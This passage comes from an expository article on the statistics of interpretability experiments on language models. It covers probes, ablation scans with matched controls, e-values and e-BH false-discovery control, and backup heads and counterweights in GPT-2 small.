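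The probe also overestimated effect sizes. For the selected features, the gradient was typically only 3–5% of the probe's slope, and in small steering experiments the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly. The gradient is less reliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's largest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most pairs.

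Features with a real link and no effect are not false discoveries, because the null hypothesis for BH concerned only the link.

### Why recorded activations can't settle the question

Suppose two units always have equal activations, and the output always equals that shared value. The network might be copying the first unit, copying the second or averaging them. All three possibilities fit every recorded prompt, so no p-value, correlation or probe computed from the recordings can distinguish them. Raising the first unit alone by 1 would distinguish them, because the output would rise by 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively.

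Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. They take any function from activations to output and add a term that is zero on all the recorded activations but grows in a direction in which the recordings never vary. The new function fits the data as well as the original. If an intervention moves the activations partly in that direction, they can choose the added term to give the intervention any average effect, positive or negative.

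More prompts leave fewer such directions, but typical scans leave many. Activations from the 300 prompts in the GPT-2 scan can vary in at most 299 directions, while 15 token positions have 11,520 coordinates in total. The proof also treats the network as an unknown function, but in practice the researcher has the weights and can compute the gradient or run the ablation.

### Where the probe goes wrong

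Guo and colleagues split the gap between the two predictions into three parts, one of which comes from curvature. If the output is low for weak activations, high for strong ones and flat within each range, a line fitted across prompts is steep even though a small change to the activation on any one prompt barely changes the output.

The probe's slope also differs from the ablation's effect because related features and activations at other token positions usually change when a feature is more active in natural text. The slope includes the effects of those changes, whereas an ablation changes only the one feature. Feature splitting can widen the difference by spreading a concept over several features.

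The last part arises because ablation removes more activation on some prompts than on others. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 2% of prompts, where each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the output. On all other prompts its activation is zero, and raising it would not change the output. Ablation lowers the output by 0.1 on average across all prompts. Multiplying the average activation (0.2) by the average sensitivity (0.01) gives 0.002, one-fiftieth of the actual effect.

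The choice of score affects which features a researcher would pick for steering. In 28 comparisons among features the scan had selected, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, and the scan's importance score did so 3 times. A scan can still supply the candidates, and gradients on fresh prompts can then rank them.

### How often ablation supports a strong link

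*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checked features of two small Pythia models by intervention. It labeled each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. From each of four autoencoders, it took the 150 features most strongly associated with their labels and ablated them on separate text. A feature counted as supported if ablating it hurt predictions of its label token more than predictions elsewhere, with a z-value above 1.96.

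Of the 405 features with a suitable control, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The study did not correct for multiple tests, but if none of the 405 features had a real effect, only about 10 would pass at this cutoff. About 182 passed, so most of these effects are real. The 55% that failed are harder to interpret, because the test may be too weak or other parts of the network may make up for the feature's loss.

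Ablations need matched controls because removing any active feature disturbs the network slightly, so with enough prompts nearly every ablation would have a statistically significant effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control in a vision model, replacing each ablation with a change of the same size at the same position that is unrelated to what the block computed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

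### E-values

The tests in an ablation scan are correlated, as they are in other scans. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), correlation can raise the FDR of BH to about log m times its target in the worst case, where m is the number of tests. For 89 tests, that is roughly 4.5 times the target.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this problem by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true, so large values are evidence against the null. It is like the money someone has after betting one dollar against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, they will have at most one dollar on average, so ending up with 300 dollars is a reason to doubt the null.

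For an ablation, the null hypothesis could be that removing the feature does more damage than removing a matched control on at most half of prompts. The researcher starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each prompt where removing the feature does more damage, and by 0.5 after every other prompt. If the null is true, the average multiplier is at most 1. If removing the feature does more damage on 75% of prompts, the running product typically passes 300 after about 44 prompts. The researcher can check the product after every prompt and stop at any time, as long as the prompts are drawn independently.

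The e-BH procedure sorts m e-values from largest to smallest. It finds the largest j for which the j-th e-value is at least m/(j × α), where α is the target false discovery rate, and reports the top j. With 89 candidates and a target of 0.05, reporting a single finding requires an e-value of at least 1,780, but if six are reported, each needs only about 297.

The proof is shorter than the one for BH. If e-BH reports R features, each has an e-value e of at least m/(R × α), so 1/R is at most α × e/m. Each reported null adds 1/R to the FDP, and therefore at most α × e/m. A null's e-value averages at most 1, so each null contributes at most α/m on average, and all the nulls together contribute at most α. The proof holds under any dependence between the e-values.

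*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the e-values of individual nulls can average more than 1, as long as these averages add up to at most m across all nulls. This allows e-values to be weighted using information from neighbouring features. A researcher could estimate weights from one set of prompts, scale them to average 1, and multiply them by e-values from an independent set. The FDR guarantee would still hold under any dependence between features.

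*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes another combination, which uses e-values from one dataset to weight p-values from another. The weights don't have to average to one, but the e-values and p-values must test the same hypotheses. If the e-values came from ablations and the p-values from a scan for association, a feature with a real effect but no association could get a very large weight and be falsely listed as associated.

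E-values often have less power than p-values. Wang and Ramdas give a formula that converts a p-value p into an e-value of 1/√p − 1. To reach 297 this way, a feature needs a p-value of about 0.00001, whereas the threshold for the last of six findings is 0.003 under BH and 0.0007 under the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. E-values are more useful when an experiment produces them directly, as in the betting example.

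### Six of 89 features

Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applied e-BH to ablations in GPT-2 small on the puzzle about John and Mary. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, e-BH selected six of 89 candidate features, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

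Knockoffs with a Gaussian model, the method Enkhbayar had used for sentiment, selected none of the 89 features on the same data. This may be only weak evidence about whether the features matter, because at a target of 0.05 the standard knockoff rule must select either at least 20 features or none. If only six of the 89 matter, it will usually select none, however strong those six are.

The two methods also test different things. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about a label once the other features are known, and ablation tests whether removing the feature harms the output. A feature that is equally active on every prompt can't predict which prompts the model gets right, but removing it might ruin the model's performance on all of them. A feature can also carry information that later layers don't use. Khera's result therefore doesn't show that either method is wrong about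 the features it selects or leaves out.

### Could clusters of single-word features supply weights?

Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million features from six language models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. The directions of these features had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.103, 4.7 times the figure for the remaining features.

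They then used a second method to find such features, ablated them, and checked whether the logit for each feature's own word (its score before conversion to a probability) fell further than it did for control features of similar strength. They ran one test per layer for seven combinations of model and autoencoder and applied BH to all 208 tests, of which 178 were significant. These discoveries are about layers, so they don't identify which individual features matter.

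A similarity of 0.103 is low but could still be informative. Suppose similarities between single-word features vary around 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.036, as they would for random directions, and all other similarities vary around 0.022. Then about a third of the features with a similarity above 0.1 to a given single-word feature would also be single-word features, compared with 1.3% of the whole layer. Single-word features are also almost never active together, so their activations are nearly uncorrelated and neighbours would share little noise in a scan for association.

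This would help only in a scan where single-word features in general are likely to be signals. In a scan for failures on the puzzle, a feature for "keys" might be a signal while its neighbours for other words are nulls. A researcher can also recognise single-word features from their activations, without looking at neighbours. Word type may be a better basis for weights, since ablation changed the word's logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. Depth is another option, since damage was 13 to 30 times as large in late layers as in early ones.

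Such weights may not carry over to another autoencoder. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one family of autoencoders and 9 of 26 with another. Cho and colleagues also decoded the activation vector immediately after each ablation. With the LlamaScope family, 96–98% of the ablated features' words kept roughly their previous rank among the predictions, compared with 62–91% for the autoencoders trained on Gemma models. Other features in the LlamaScope family must therefore have carried much of the same information. The two groups came from different language models, so the autoencoders may not be the only cause of this difference.

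### Backups can hide a real role

Networks can also compensate in later layers. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers help write "Mary" as the answer to the puzzle. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

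In the simplest case of a backup unit, the output copies unit A when A is active and unit B otherwise. On prompts where both are active and equal, ablating either one doesn't change the output, and B's gradient is zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit with no role. Gradients like those in Guo and colleagues' study can therefore also miss such backups.

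Conditional co-ablation removes a known set of parts first and then measures how much each other part's ablation effect grows. Given one backup head and one other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did not reveal the backups, even though it did similar damage. However, researchers must already know which parts to remove first. Testing every pair of features in the GPT-2 autoencoder would take about 302 million joint ablations.

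Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that many are counterweights, which oppose the main signal all along and stop opposing it when an ablation removes that signal. In their model, a part's contribution to the output is

contribution = own + γ × λ

where λ is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the main signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative γ. If its own contribution is 2 and γ is −2, it contributes nothing in the intact network and 2 once the signal is gone.

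In tests on true-or-false questions in four language models, 68 of 81 neurons and directions had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at other values fairly well. The 81 were chosen for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Ablating one part can understate its role, whether backups switch on or stop pushing back.

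This also makes the replacement value part of the hypothesis. Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average activation correspond to different values of λ, and both values vary between prompts. Two ablation scans of the same units could therefore disagree even if neither contains a statistical error.

Backups might also explain why Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi saw no improvement after ablating feature 17,491. Any of the nine other features with almost equally large differences might have kept the model's answers wrong, so ablating all ten together would better test whether this group causes the failures.

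### Stating what an intervention shows

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines each result as an average score over a stated set of prompts and interventions, and gives a confidence interval for that average that stays valid however often the researcher checks it. In one test on the puzzle, the researcher copies the activations of chosen heads from a normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Copying only the three name movers restored an estimated 96% of the behaviour, and 110 samples were enough to establish that the true average was at least 90%.

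In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the same three heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 11%. This is compatible with the copying result, because copying tests whether the heads are enough to produce the behaviour, while removal tests whether they are necessary for it. A claim that the heads are "important" could mean that they are sufficient or that they are necessary.

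The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept half the units of one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when the test swapped each unit's activation with probability 0.1, and 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5. A narrow confidence interval around either figure doesn't show which test is the right one. The paper also acknowledges that it can't establish whether an explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

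Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal conclusion. For an ablation, one assumption is that the property is located in the removed part rather than spread across many parts. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic publication details, so they were very unlikely to find such a section.

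Lin and Liu answer three objections. They respond to the view that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. They respond to the view that formal rules are premature by arguing that researchers already rely on these assumptions and could state them within any framework. Others may worry that the statements would become boilerplate, and Lin and Liu rely on reviewers to tell substantive statements from empty ones.

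Boilerplate seems the most serious of these problems, but a statement is harder to fake if the researcher names an experiment that could prove it wrong. For example, a researcher might state the assumption that no other heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues tested this assumption with a joint ablation and found it to be false.
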